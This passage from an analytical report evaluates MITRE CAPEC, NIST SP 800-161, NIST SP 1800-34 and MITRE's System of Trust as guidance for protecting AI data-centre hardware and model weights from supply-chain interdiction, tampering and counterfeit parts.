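| Disposal | 1 | Data recovered from discarded devices |

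The figures in the table add up to 68 because 18 of the patterns under sustainment also appear at an earlier stage. Without the repeats, there are 50 patterns, one fewer than MITRE's total.

Distribution has one meta pattern and three standard patterns. Only CAPEC-522 is specifically about hardware in transit. Of the other two standard patterns, one concerns malicious software and the other an assembly site where an attacker has altered the procedures. Some of Miller's shipment attacks seem to have moved to other categories. In A11, for example, an attacker in a shipping channel substitutes an altered part for a "tested and approved" one. CAPEC-531 describes the same substitution in similar words, but the attacker works directly on the system and MITRE lists the pattern under sustainment.

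CAPEC has only one pattern under acquisition and deployment, in which someone feeds bad data into a system during configuration. It does not cover staff who accept a tampered server without opening it, or a supplier's technician who adds something during installation. The gap is odd because buyers can check so much at this stage. CAPEC-522 includes inspection on arrival, but a buyer who looks under acquisition and deployment, the stage when that inspection happens, will not find it.

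Disposal also has only one pattern, CAPEC-675, but it fits weight theft well. The attacker obtains discarded or recycled equipment and recovers information from its memory chips and drives. MITRE lists intellectual property among the things at risk, which makes the aim of theft much clearer than in CAPEC-522. The pattern would cover a thief who buys old drives to find encrypted weights.

CAPEC covers hardware best at the sustainment stage, which is useful for AI data centres because they constantly need repairs. The patterns include counterfeit components that reach a repair through a small supplier, and altered parts sold on the grey market, outside the manufacturer's authorised channels. MITRE expects buyers to turn to the grey market when a part is no longer in regular supply or when the price is attractive. Buyers of AI hardware might do so while the part is still new, because demand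 exceeds supply.

These numbers show how finely MITRE has divided each stage and do not measure risk. Four patterns cover faking the descriptive data attached to files and open-source software, such as a package's popularity, and the whole of distribution also has four. Only about five of the 20 patterns under development and production are mainly about hardware. A few good patterns can be enough, and CAPEC-522 is more thorough than many, but a buyer whose problem it does not quite fit has no second pattern to use.

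### Thin coverage of hardware and buildings

A reader interested in physical attacks would probably start with two categories outside the supply-chain view. The larger, *Hardware* (category 515), lists 24 meta patterns. One is hardware fault injection, which means disturbing a chip, for instance with a sudden change in voltage, so that it makes an error the attacker can use. Another is reverse engineering, which means studying a device to find out how it works. The list also includes hardware integrity attacks and the patterns for tampering during manufacture and distribution.

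Many of the 24 patterns are not obviously about hardware. Identity spoofing, privilege abuse and the use of known domain credentials, for example, are usually attacks on software or accounts. They may be included because of the links to CWE, since some attacks on software have close counterparts in chip design. A reader who wants to protect a server therefore has to pick out the relevant third of the list.

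One sentence in the category's summary bears directly on model weights. MITRE writes that sophisticated attackers may apply sensors to parts of a motherboard "to read data as it traverses the system bus", the connection between a computer's components. This is similar to the Hermes attack on GPU traffic. Because the sentence is in a category summary, it has no accompanying steps, prerequisites or countermeasures. The hardware list also omits interception, the meta pattern that seems to fit it best.

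MITRE's *Physical Security* category (514) has seven meta patterns, four of which are also in the hardware category. The other three are interception, physical theft and bypassing physical security, which covers getting past locks and other access controls. Obstruction, one of the shared patterns, includes destroying equipment. In its two-sentence summary of the category, MITRE says only that these attacks exploit weaknesses in a system's physical security. MITRE last changed the category in July 2020, two years before it last changed the hardware category.

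The pattern "physically hacking hardware", one level down, may be more useful for an AI data centre. An attacker exploits a weakness in access control to reach installed equipment, then alters it or secretly replaces a component. This links entering the building to tampering with the server, which the category page does not. The pattern fits an intruder better than a bribed technician, who already has permission to enter and may have been asked to open the machine.

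The level of detail varies widely, even among neighbouring patterns. One detailed pattern under "physically hacking hardware" covers the password on drives that use ATA, an older way of connecting storage to a computer. MITRE explains how an attacker moves the drive to a machine without ATA's security features and resets the password there. AI servers mostly use newer drives, so few data centres will need this pattern. "Hardware component substitution" could apply to any server in the building, but its description is two sentences long.

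A security team could use these categories as a checklist to make sure it hasn't overlooked theft or locks. They are less useful for deciding which doors, racks or connections to protect first, because category pages don't rank the patterns they list and meta patterns are abstract by design.

### A catalogue without updates since 2023

MITRE released the current version of CAPEC, 3.9, on 24 January 2023. The CAPEC news page lists no later release and no announcement that the catalogue has been retired. In the last item, from March 2023, MITRE thanks users for answering a survey. The CAPEC-522 page still showed version 3.9 in December 2026.

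MITRE used to update CAPEC much more often. It released three versions in the eleven months to January 2023, and held its first meeting for CAPEC users in February 2022, with a session on the future of the programme. MITRE has continued to update its other catalogues. CWE reached version 5.0 on 28 October 2026, with 956 weaknesses and new labels for the stages in which AI and hardware products are developed, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Engineers from Intel, Siemens and other companies helped to write one of its new hardware entries. In the same month, MITRE expanded ATT&CK with more techniques that use or target AI. CAPEC's links to ATT&CK are still based on ATT&CK version 12, which is eight versions behind the current one.

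CWE catalogues flaws in products, so its progress still leaves a gap for interdiction. An attacker can tamper with a server in a warehouse even if it had no flaws when it left the factory.

The CAPEC website also doesn't show which entries MITRE regards as finished. Entries used to carry a status such as "draft", but in 2022 Summers, a member of MITRE's CAPEC team, told users that the site would stop displaying it because system designers took "draft" to mean that the information was incomplete. The status remains in the downloadable data. The change may have prevented some misunderstandings, but it removed a warning from entries that were in fact incomplete.

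The age of CAPEC's advice matters less for the physical part of an attack than it would for software. An attacker still has to find the crate, open it, alter the contents and close it again. Vetted couriers and coated circuit boards are as useful as they were in 2014. The older advice is better in one respect, because CAPEC-522 still recommends physical inspection, which MITRE has dropped from ATT&CK.

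The countermeasures that depend on technology have aged worse than the others. CAPEC-522 does not mention attestation, which would catch many replaced components. These include a network card that works just like the original, as long as the attacker could not copy the original's cryptographic identity. A laboratory that relies on CAPEC-522 would have to add attestation itself and keep the inspection for added chips, which attestation can miss.

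## NIST SP 800-161 and its controls against tampering and counterfeits

CAPEC describes a diverted shipment in some detail from the attacker's side but gives the buyer only three pieces of advice. By contrast, NIST SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), devotes very few of its 300-odd pages to how an attacker would tamper with technology and most of them to what an organisation should do when it buys technology. NIST calls this work cybersecurity supply chain risk management, or C-SCRM.

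### A guideline for federal agencies

NIST published the first edition of SP 800-161 in 2015, issued Revision 1 in May 2022 and corrected it in November 2024. NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management*, a web page updated on 12 November 2026, lists no later revision. NIST has instead added companion documents. Its guide to system plans, revised in June 2026, now covers a supply-chain plan as well as the security and privacy plans, according to NIST's *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*. In July, NIST (2026) published a quick-start guide to researching suppliers.

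NIST wrote SP 800-161 under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which governs the security of federal agencies' computer systems. National security systems are exempt unless the officials responsible for them decide otherwise, and companies can use the guideline voluntarily. An AI laboratory would have to follow it only if a customer, such as a federal agency, wrote some of the controls into a contract. An agency buying a cloud service would first apply FedRAMP, a separate federal security programme, and use SP 800-161 for what FedRAMP doesn't cover.

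The guideline divides the work among three levels of an organisation. At Level 1 (enterprise), senior executives set a strategy and decide how much risk to accept. At Level 2 (mission and business process), managers adapt the strategy to their own programmes. At Level 3 (operational), the people who build and run a system write its supply-chain plan and apply the controls. In an AI laboratory, the directors might decide to pay for protection against theft by a state. The head of computing might then restrict purchases to certain resellers, and the team at the loading dock would open the crates. The levels do not specify when in a server's life the danger arises.

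Most of the controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. Boyens and colleagues selected the controls relevant to supply chains, added guidance to each and wrote two new ones. Each control has a code for its family, such as SR for supply chain risk management, PE for physical and environmental protection, and MA for maintenance. A buyer needs both documents because SP 800-161 usually contains only the added guidance, and the requirement is in SP 800-53.

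Many of those requirements have blanks for the buyer to fill in. In *SR*, an online copy of SP 800-53's basic supply-chain controls, SR-3 includes the instruction "Employ the following controls to protect against supply chain risks", but the buyer has to supply the list of controls.

### Controls that bear on hardware

NIST marks some controls as a baseline, a minimum set that each organisation then adjusts. The baseline consists of SP 800-53's controls for low-impact systems, where a breach would do the least harm, plus a few additions.

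| Control | What the buyer should do | What the buyer has to decide | In the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance (SR-4) | Document where systems and components came from, throughout their lives | How far back to trace a part | No |
| Tamper resistance and detection (SR-9) | Protect at least the critical components | Which components are critical, and how to protect them | No |
| Inspection (SR-10) | Inspect at least the critical systems and components, before use and periodically afterwards | How to inspect, and how often | Yes |
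| Component authenticity (SR-11) | Have a policy against counterfeits, use authorised suppliers where possible and report fakes | Which suppliers to approve | Yes |
| Disposal (SR-12) and media sanitisation (MP-6) | Set disposal procedures and remove data before reusing or discarding equipment | How to remove the data | Yes |
| Delivery and removal (PE-16) | Secure the transport, validate what arrives and verify that data has been removed | What counts as secure or validated | Yes |
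| Asset monitoring and tracking (PE-20) | Track equipment in transit and in storage, where practical | Which equipment, and with what technology | No |
| Maintenance personnel (MA-5) | Apply the same controls to contractors as to staff | How to vet and supervise them | Yes |
| Timely maintenance (MA-6) | Buy spare parts from the manufacturer or authorised sellers | When to risk an unauthorised seller | No |

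The baseline includes SR-10, under which the buyer checks that protections against tampering are in place and looks for signs of tampering. But it leaves out SR-9, the control for putting those protections in place. A buyer who follows only the baseline could therefore inspect a delivery for seals that the supplier was never asked to add.

SR-10 also applies mainly to "critical" components, and the analysis that identifies them (RA-9) is outside the baseline too. For an AI rack with about a million components, that analysis largely determines what the inspectors look at. A buyer who ranks parts by price would put the accelerators first and might leave out the BMC, a cheap chip with control over the whole server. The baseline is probably too weak for a laboratory that holds valuable weights, and NIST expects organisations to add controls as well as remove them.

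The guidance on provenance is disappointing for hardware. It has one sentence on systems and components in general, then turns to software bills of materials, which list the parts in a piece of software. NIST said when it released Revision 1 that the work was part of its response to the software supply chain sections of a 2021 executive order, which may explain this focus.

PE-20 addresses interdiction more directly. NIST recommends location technologies such as radio tags partly because they help protect against someone "diverting" equipment to replace it with a counterfeit. Interdiction depends on nobody noticing the delay, and a tag that reports its position could expose even a short detour. This only works if someone is monitoring the tag and the attacker cannot remove it from the equipment and leave it on the lorry.

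Under MA-8, one of the two new controls, the buyer monitors how components perform and reports unusual results to suppliers and to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, which collects information on suspected counterfeits. NIST mainly wants better planning and more reliable parts, but the same records could also expose the slow counterfeit servers in the invented case described earlier, or accelerators that a malicious foundry has designed to wear out early. Hardware in a large AI data centre fails so often that the total number of failures would reveal little, so the laboratory would need failure rates by supplier and batch.

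NIST also briefly addresses the theft of information from a facility. Under an enhancement to the physical access control PE-3, security checks should account for covert listening devices, such as wiretaps and other eavesdropping equipment, that can send sensitive information out. A hardware implant with its own radio would fit this description, but a guard searching for listening devices would not normally open a server.

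### The risk exposure framework and a counterfeit part

An organisation can use the risk exposure framework in Appendix C to choose among the controls. It first plans the exercise and describes its situation, including who might attack and with what resources. It then lists possible attacks, estimates the harm each would do, selects controls and later checks whether they worked. It records the results in a form, where risk exposure is impact multiplied by likelihood. If the exposure is higher than the organisation will accept, it looks for controls that would reduce it at a reasonable cost.

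Boyens and colleagues fill in the form for six invented scenarios. In the second, which concerns counterfeits, a company has a system containing over 1,000 units of a $200 telecommunications part, and about 10% need replacing each year. The original manufacturer has stopped making the part. Switching to its newer version would require about $1 million in changes to the system. The alternative is to buy old stock from other sellers. Counterfeiters also sell in this market, and their copies look identical to the original but use poorer materials.

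| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat source | A counterfeit part in the supply chain |
| Vulnerability | The manufacturer no longer makes the part, and purchasing staff are unable or unwilling to buy only genuine ones |
| Outcome | Parts fail more often and cause more outages |
| Impact | Moderate: one to four hours of downtime |
| Likelihood | High: a 25% chance per year of premature failure |
| Risk exposure | Medium: 99.4% uptime, against a requirement of 99.9% |
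| Acceptable risk | Low: less than a 10% chance per year of missing 99% uptime |
| Options | Better testing, a more robust design and more suppliers for $180,000, or the new part for $1 million |
| Remaining risk | Low: an 8% chance per year of failures that cause downtime |

The company chooses the $180,000 option, with $80,000 for stricter purchasing and testing and $100,000 for engineering. Trained staff inspect the parts using digital imaging, check signatures and serial numbers, and run electrical tests on a sample. New parts stay in escrow until they pass. These steps are more specific than anything in the guidance for SR-10, so a buyer who wants to know how to inspect hardware would benefit from reading the example as well as the control.

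An uptime of 99.4% misses the contract's requirement of 99.9% but meets the 99% in the form's acceptable-risk field. Read literally, the form describes a risk that the company could accept without spending anything. The 99% is probably a mistake for 99.9%, the figure used everywhere else in the scenario.

Boyens and colleagues estimate that if every replacement part were counterfeit and failed after two years, the system would cost $160,000 more over ten years. This matches buying 100 extra parts a year at $200 each, from the third year to the tenth. The programme costs $180,000, so it would lose money on parts alone. It pays for itself only when the company adds the cost of outages and repair staff, which the form does not express in dollars. The $160,000 estimate also seems too low, because the parts that replace failed counterfeits could be counterfeit too.

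A smaller problem is that the form omits SR-11, component authenticity, which the text cites for the step of validating that parts are genuine. The form instead cites controls on outside services, developers, planning and supplier diversity. Anyone who copied only the form would miss the control that most directly addresses counterfeits.

A laboratory could use the same form for an implanted server, but the estimates would be much harder to make. A company can learn from its repair records how often bad counterfeits fail, but a server with a good implant keeps working normally. NIST prefers estimates based on historical data, and there is hardly any public data on how often somebody intercepts an AI server.

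### Buying a rack of accelerators

Suppose a laboratory plans to buy a rack of accelerators to run its best model. Before approaching a seller, it carries out the criticality analysis (RA-9) and lists the parts that could give access to the weights or their encryption keys. The list would include the accelerators, BMCs, network cards and drives, but not the rack's metal frame. The laboratory also assesses possible suppliers (SR-6), perhaps using a scoring method such as MITRE's System of Trust.

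The laboratory next writes the contract. NIST warns buyers against a general clause such as "ensure compliance with NIST SP 800-161, Rev. 1 controls", so the laboratory has to choose specific controls and write its own wording for them. Under SR-5, it could require tamper-evident packaging and controlled distribution, or use a "blind" purchase, much as Miller suggested, to hide the buyer's identity from at least the freight company. Under SR-3(3), the seller passes the chosen requirements down to its subcontractors, which matters because a warehouse or haulier may have no contract with the laboratory.

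NIST acknowledges that such demands can raise prices and that some suppliers may decline to bid. This is a bigger problem for accelerators than for most equipment, because buyers are competing for scarce hardware and have little leverage over a seller who can turn to another customer.

During assembly, the manufacturer records which components went into each server (SR-4). Before shipping, it applies the agreed protection against tampering (SR-9), such as seals on the cases. The laboratory tracks the crates in transit (PE-20) and compares their route and timing with the plan. If a crate spends an unexplained night in a warehouse, staff know which servers to examine most closely.

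At the loading dock, staff validate the delivery (PE-16) and inspect the critical parts (SR-10). They check the seals, open at least some of the servers and look for anything that does not belong. NIST does not describe what an altered board looks like, and staff could miss a small chip in a visual check.

Staff then check that the components are genuine (SR-11) and that the firmware carries a valid digital signature (SI-7). When the rack passes, they enter its components in the laboratory's inventory (CM-8) so that they can check later repairs against the record. The laboratory should keep its weights and keys off the machines until the rack passes, so that a server that fails inspection delays the project but exposes no secrets.

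SP 800-161 does fairly well on three of the four coverage questions. Its list of threats includes an adversary who intercepts hardware from a legitimate supplier and then modifies or replaces it. This describes an added chip better than CAPEC-522, which covers only replacement. Controls PE-16 and PE-20 identify transport and delivery as the points of danger. The advice runs from contract to disposal, and its main weakness is that it does not explain how to carry out the inspection. The question about the attacker is harder to answer, because SP 800-161 does not specify whether its controls would stop a counterfeiter, a spy or both.

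### Checking a delivered computer electronically

NIST has tested one way of carrying out the acceptance step. Volume B of the practice guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34; Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype for checking that a delivered computer contains the parts it left the factory with. The project covered laptops first and then servers from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel. Seagate contributed drives, and the US National Security Agency supplied software and expertise.

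The method uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds cryptographic keys. At the factory, the manufacturer makes a list of the computer's components and signs it, producing a "platform certificate" tied to that computer's TPM. When the computer arrives, the buyer's software verifies the signature, checks that the certificate belongs to this TPM and scans the components. Dell's tool reports any difference as a mismatch and logs the expected and detected components. The buyer can repeat the scan once the computer is in use, to catch a part that somebody swapped during a repair.

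Diamond and colleagues recommend testing new machines on a quarantine network, or otherwise isolating them, until they pass. If a server contains an implant, isolation limits what the implant can reach while the buyer is still checking.

The strength of the check depends on how a component proves its identity. Intel's tool compares details such as part and serial numbers, so a counterfeiter who programmed a fake part to report the original's numbers could presumably pass. Seagate's drives allow a stronger check. The software sends the drive a fresh challenge, and the drive signs its reply with a secret key unique to that drive, so a fake would need the key as well as the serial number. The software also requests a signed measurement of the drive's firmware and compares it with a known good value. In the prototype, the team received those values directly from Seagate, but ideally buyers would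 have a published list.

The method should catch a different drive, a missing memory module or a replaced motherboard. It cannot detect a change that the manufacturer has included in the certificate, such as a compromised component fitted before the factory scan. Like other forms of attestation, it can also miss an added chip. The project excluded changes to the operating system and any protection that the customer cannot verify electronically, such as X-rays, seals and inspection with a magnifying glass.

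The prototype also has a gap for AI servers, because the components that Diamond and colleagues list for Intel's scan include the motherboard, processor, memory modules, power supplies and drives, but no GPUs. An accelerator can hold an entire small model in its memory, so a laboratory would want to authenticate it in the same way as the Seagate drives. NVIDIA or another manufacturer may well provide such a check separately, but the prototype does not show that it would work as part of the same acceptance test.

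Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker and try to defeat a defence, and that some of the tools were proofs of concept, not yet commercial products. They showed that buyers could compare a computer with its factory record, but did not measure how often a skilled attacker would get past the comparison.

### Evidence that buyers use the guidance

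In December 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published the best-known outside review of supply-chain risk management at major federal agencies. It based the review mainly on the 2015 edition of SP 800-161. According to the *Standards Crosswalk* (2021) from NASA SEWP, a programme through which agencies buy IT equipment, GAO found that agencies were still working towards many of the recommended activities and wanted more guidance on where the recommendations applied. The activities GAO expected included a procedure for detecting counterfeit and compromised products before putting them into use, which an AI laboratory would need to catch a tampered server.

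The NASA team described "abundant confusion" about who should do what. The 2015 edition had more than 150 controls and enhancements, and the team understood it to apply to high-impact systems. Revision 1 may have reduced the confusion by specifying which parts each type of reader should use and by providing templates for plans. It also added work, because NIST now recommends the guidance for systems at every impact level.

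The NASA team looked for a shortcut in ISO 20243, an international supplier standard on tainted and counterfeit products. Nearly 50 of the programme's contract holders were certified under it. Asking for a certificate is much easier than checking dozens of controls and may help a buyer choose a supplier. However, a certificate covers the supplier's processes and does not show what happened to a particular crate after it left the warehouse.

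By July 2026, NIST was calling the content of Revision 1 "widely adopted", but its announcement gave no figures, and adoption could mean anything from writing a policy to opening every server. The GAO and NASA evidence is more than five years old and concerns federal agencies, whose priorities differ from those of an AI company. It supports only the conclusion that publishing the guidance did not quickly lead agencies to carry it out.

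### Controls without a stated attacker

One explanation is that guidance without a stated attacker turns into paperwork. An organisation can write a policy, appoint a committee and file a plan without deciding whom it wants to stop. The assessment material in *SR* partly supports this explanation. To check SR-3, an assessor can look at policies, plans, contracts and inventories, interview staff and test the process for finding weaknesses. An organisation could do well on most of this without anyone having examined a delivered server. NIST is evidently aware of the danger, since it warns in its discussion of SR-1 that simply restating the controls does not amount to a policy.

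NIST holds that no single assumed attacker would suit every reader of SP 800-161. Its readers range from small agencies buying laptops to departments running critical systems, and a small agency that followed a list of measures against foreign intelligence services would waste most of its money. NIST therefore tells organisations to select controls according to their own threats, operations and information, and to compare the cost of each control with the risk of going without it.

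According to NASA SEWP, a December 2020 US Department of Defense instruction sorts purchases by how much risk the department can tolerate and tailors protections to each group. Computers for the department's grocery stores fall into the most tolerant group, where buyers use approved product lists and industry standards. Wireless networks at a forward base need more protection, and the instruction requires SP 800-161 starting at this level. For nuclear command and control, buyers add several further measures, including help from intelligence and counterintelligence staff. The instruction makes the guidance more useful because the department has already decided which purchases matter most.

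This is a good defence of leaving the choice of attacker to the buyer, but the buyer still has to make it. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose inspections cost C dollars a year, a successful theft would cost the laboratory L dollars, and inspections stop a fraction r of attempts that would otherwise succeed. The inspections pay for themselves if the yearly chance of such an attempt is higher than

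p = C / (r × L)

This example uses the $180,000 inspection cost from the counterfeit scenario and an illustrative loss of $100 million. If inspections would stop 90% of attempts by a careless criminal, they are worth paying for when the yearly chance of an attempt is above 0.2%. If they would stop only 5% of attempts by a state, the chance has to be above 3.6%, which is eighteen times as high. A laboratory therefore cannot soundly estimate r without considering who the attacker is.

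NIST's form has a field for the threat source, but NIST's own examples show that it is easy to fill in unhelpfully. In the counterfeit scenario, the entry is a fake part rather than the people who made it. The entry is more useful in the third scenario, on industrial espionage, where a chip company considers using a factory in a country with a history of stealing technology. The threat source there is a state with significant resources. The committee studying the plan estimates a 30% chance that the state could exploit or secretly modify the chips.

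The committee then considers three responses. Better tracing would raise costs by 20% and reduce the impact by 10%. Stricter provenance and information controls would also raise costs by 20% but reduce the impact by 20%. A different supplier would raise costs by 40% and reduce the impact by 80%, the best value of the three. The committee instead chooses labels that are difficult to copy, limits on the information it shares, and provenance records, and concludes that these bring the risk back to its previous level.

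That conclusion is hard to accept because the committee identified a state as the attacker, then chose measures better suited to a weaker one. Labels can help expose a part that somebody swaps after it leaves the factory. They do much less against a state that can influence the factory, because altered chips could leave with genuine labels and a provenance record that correctly shows their origin but doesn't reveal the change.

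The objection is partly right. SP 800-161 gives buyers a place to describe the attacker, but its controls don't help them check whether a measure would work against that attacker. A laboratory could fill this gap by adding a column to its supply-chain plan that briefly explains how the named attacker might get around each control. For example, the column would probably note that a state that intercepts shipments can replace tamper-evident tape, and the laboratory would know to spend its money on another measure.

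## MITRE's System of Trust and how it rates suppliers and products

A buyer who follows SP 800-161 has to assess suppliers before signing a contract. MITRE's System of Trust gives the buyer a catalogue of yes-or-no questions for this assessment, on topics from a supplier's profits to its packaging, and a method for turning the answers into ratings.

### Fifteen kinds of risk

According to MITRE's *Resources*, MITRE was giving talks on the System of Trust by July 2020 and tried it out later that year. It launched the system publicly in June 2022 at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. MITRE (2022) presented it as a free and open platform with 14 risk areas and more than 2,200 questions. In March 2023, MITRE introduced a web application called the Risk Model Manager and a community group of 30 members, including chip makers and organisations from finance, energy, defence and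 telecommunications (MITRE, 2023).

The current version, 1.4.1, dates from 22 September 2025. It contains 701 risk factors, 1,363 risk measures and 243 categories (MITRE, 2025). This version was still on the MITRE website in June 2026.

It is hard to tell whether the catalogue has grown since the launch. The factors and measures in version 1.4.1 add up to 2,064, fewer than the 2,200 items reported at launch, so MITRE may have removed some material or changed how it counts. The original figure is also unclear, because the launch announcement described the items as questions, while Martin (2022), in *Leveraging a Tailorable Holistic Perspective of Supply Chain Risk*, described them as possible risks.

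The catalogue has three branches and 15 top-level categories.

| Branch | Top-level categories |
|---|---|
| Suppliers | Financial stability; organisational security; susceptibility to attack; quality culture; organisational effectiveness; ethics; external influences |
| Supplies (products) | Malicious taint; counterfeit; hygiene; availability |
| Services | Quality; resilience; security; integrity |

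Each category divides into narrower ones and then into risk factors. A risk factor is something that might be wrong with a supplier or product, and a risk measure is a question that helps the buyer find out whether it is. For instance, one path leads from supplies to malicious taint, then to packaging integrity, and then to the risk factor "Box packaging does not have anti-tamper measures". One of its measures is "Does the contract not call for shrink wrapping or other protective measures?"

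A "yes" to the shrink-wrap question indicates a risk, but a "yes" to "Is there controlled access for personnel (positive identification) to manufacturing facilities?" is reassuring. A buyer who simply counted the yeses would therefore get a meaningless total.

### Many questions about factories and one about transport

Malicious taint is MITRE's term for harm that somebody deliberately introduces into a product, so a tampered server clearly belongs in this chapter. The chapter has 50 risk factors in nine categories, five of which matter most for hardware. MITRE calls its factors "measurable", but 26 of these 50 have no measures.

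| Category | Risk factors | Factors with measures | Different measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 10 | 6 | 37 |
| Facilities | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Packaging | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Logistics and transport | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The manufacturing measures include whether a circuit-board maker restricts its assembly areas to authorised staff, and whether the equipment used to make chips comes from a supplier that a country of concern controls. Perhaps the most useful measure for AI servers is whether testing shows that a finished board "implements or provides only its intended functionality". An honest yes would be good evidence that nobody had added a chip to the board before the test. Few manufacturers could honestly say yes, because confirming that a board does what it should is much easier than ruling out everything else it might do.

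Of the 19 facilities measures, 18 concern the results of assessments under ISA 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. One, for example, is whether an assessment of the factory led to significant findings. None of the 18 covers whether an assessment took place. A factory that has never been assessed has no findings, so a careless buyer could record a clean result when they should leave all 18 measures unanswered.

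The four transport factors describe real weaknesses, such as logistics staff who don't know the chain-of-custody procedures (the rules for recording who has held the goods) and sensitive products kept in ordinary storage. But the only measure for them is the question "Does the company not leverage a Transportation Management Systems (TMS)?" A TMS is software for planning and recording shipments. It might help reveal a suspicious delay, but a company with an excellent TMS could still leave servers unguarded overnight.

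The System of Trust lists two more measures, on outsourced transport between factories, under software supply chains, where few hardware buyers would look. MITRE's definition of a supplier's organisational security also includes transport, so a buyer should check the chapter on it for further questions.

MITRE repeats the same five packaging measures for boxes, pallets and shipping containers. A laboratory buying AI servers could answer the shrink-wrap question by reading its own contract. It could also ask the server maker another of MITRE's questions, "Does the company not perform inspections upon receipt of sub-supplier material and packaging?" The questions are practical, but repeating them could distort a score because one bad answer may count three times unless the buyer adjusts for it.

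Some of the packaging factors that lack measures would be valuable, such as whether the supplier offers help to customers who suspect tampering. A laboratory that found an unfamiliar chip on a motherboard would urgently need to know whether the manufacturer had put it there.

One maintenance risk factor is a repair firm that charges much less than the manufacturer, because someone who wants to tamper with the equipment may be subsidising the firm. This seems far-fetched for most computers, but less so for a data centre that stores model weights. The System of Trust has no measures for maintenance, which is a serious gap for AI data centres, but a buyer could use CAPEC's maintenance patterns to write the missing questions.

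The factor closest to interdiction is RF-96, "Chips may be tainted or maliciously tampered with", which MITRE lists under manufacturing. Its definition includes attackers who intercept semiconductors between production and delivery. RF-96 has no measures either, and it doesn't mention finished servers.

### Fake parts, grey markets and suspicious connections

The counterfeit chapter is stronger on physical inspection. Many of its measures involve comparing a chip or board with a known genuine one to find a wrong logo, an odd typeface or a misspelled word. Others use X-rays to find broken wires inside a chip, or an acoustic microscope to find old markings under a new coating. These tests suit the usual kind of counterfeit, a used or inferior part that someone has relabelled. Checking the logo and typeface would not reveal an extra chip on a genuine motherboard.

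Three measures are specific to GPUs. The buyer checks whether an authoritative body, such as the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, has substantiated a report of a counterfeit GPU from the chip, board or device maker. A confirmed report would be useful, but its absence means little for a new accelerator that few outsiders have examined.

The chapter also covers unsanctioned manufacturing, in which an authorised factory makes more products than it is permitted to, perhaps on an extra shift. These parts could be perfect copies and pass every physical test. Only one of the six factors on this subject has measures, and they concern production line speed.

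One measure on counterfeit boards begins with the words "A new risk measure t8hkw5", evidently left over from editing. The error is harmless, but it suggests that few people had worked through this part of the catalogue before MITRE published it.

The hygiene chapter, which covers whether a product performs and stays secure as expected, has some relevant measures. One is "Is the product available on the gray market?" For a scarce accelerator the answer is probably yes, but this would count equally against every seller, so it would not help a laboratory choose between them.

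Another is whether the product sends data to a country of concern. This might have flagged the counterfeit servers in the invented case from Boyens and colleagues, but an attacker could get past it by renting a server in a friendly country.

The hygiene chapter also has five factors on resisting tampering. Four concern a root of trust, a component, such as a security chip, that the device's other security checks rely on. Attestation requires a root of trust. None of the five factors has a measure, so the buyer has to decide what counts as adequate.

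On the four coverage questions, the System of Trust is better at naming hardware risks and placing them in a product's life cycle than at describing how to mitigate them. MITRE refers elsewhere to mitigations for individual risks, but the malicious taint and counterfeit chapters contain only definitions and questions. The supplier branch covers states more explicitly than CAPEC-522 because it includes ties to foreign intelligence services. But a buyer cannot tell from the packaging measures whether any packaging would stop a state attacker.

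### Profiles, weights and scores

The System of Trust has 1,363 questions, too many to answer about every supplier. MITRE's *SoT Body of Knowledge* acknowledges that a list of every risk is unworkable on its own, so buyers choose a subset, called a profile. MITRE's *Customization* mentions a draft profile for organisations that are "Highly Sensitive to Foreign Influence". This profile might be a reasonable starting point for an AI laboratory, which would then have to add questions about shipping and repairs.

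MITRE's *SoT Supply Chain Assessment Process* (2025) sets out the steps of an assessment. The buyer lists the suppliers to assess, picks the relevant risk factors and reviews the choice with project staff. The buyer then weights each factor and measure by importance and decides where to find the answers. Assessors collect public information first and approach individual companies afterwards. They treat questions they cannot answer as residual risks, then plan how to respond to these and to the confirmed risks.

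In MITRE's example, the first profile had 116 risk factors, all about suppliers. Staff could have shortened the list when they reviewed it, but they extended it to 183 factors with 445 measures. Applying that profile to 11 suppliers, the number in MITRE's first pilot, would require 4,895 answers. A laboratory with a handful of server suppliers could assess them this way, but probably not minor suppliers such as every company that sells it cables.

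The weights let buyers set their own priorities. MITRE's *Scoring Risk* explains that foreign ownership can rule out a supplier for a government agency but matter less to a company. The answers and weights go into a scoring algorithm, which MITRE's *System of Trust Framework* outlines without giving a formula. Users can also change how the algorithm combines the answers.

MITRE warns in its scoring guidance that combining answers can hide problems, because a few serious findings can be "diluted by low-risk findings" elsewhere. MITRE's *SoT Assessment* states that the top-level areas "do not easily or usefully combine". For example, a supplier's healthy finances and good security do not make up for delivering tainted goods. MITRE therefore recommends radar charts that plot each category on its own axis, with further charts for its subcategories.

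This is good advice, but MITRE doesn't always follow it. It describes combining answers into "an overall trustworthiness finding", and it published overall scores for the companies in its first pilot. A busy purchasing department will probably prefer one number to a set of charts.

### Two invented suppliers

A hypothetical example shows how much the weights matter. Its suppliers, numbers and formula do not come from MITRE. Supplier A is rich but careless with shipments, while Supplier B has shaky finances but ships very carefully. A laboratory asks each supplier 40 questions. Six are about shipping and packaging, which matches the number of distinct measures in MITRE's two categories on those subjects.

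The score is a weighted average:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the shares of risky answers on finances, factory security and shipping. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. A lower score is better.

| | Questions | Risky answers, Supplier A | Risky answers, Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 20 | 1 (5%) | 8 (40%) |
| Factory security | 14 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |
| Shipping and packaging | 6 | 6 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
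| Score if each question counts equally | 40 | 20% | 25% |
| Score if each category counts equally | 40 | 37% | 18% |

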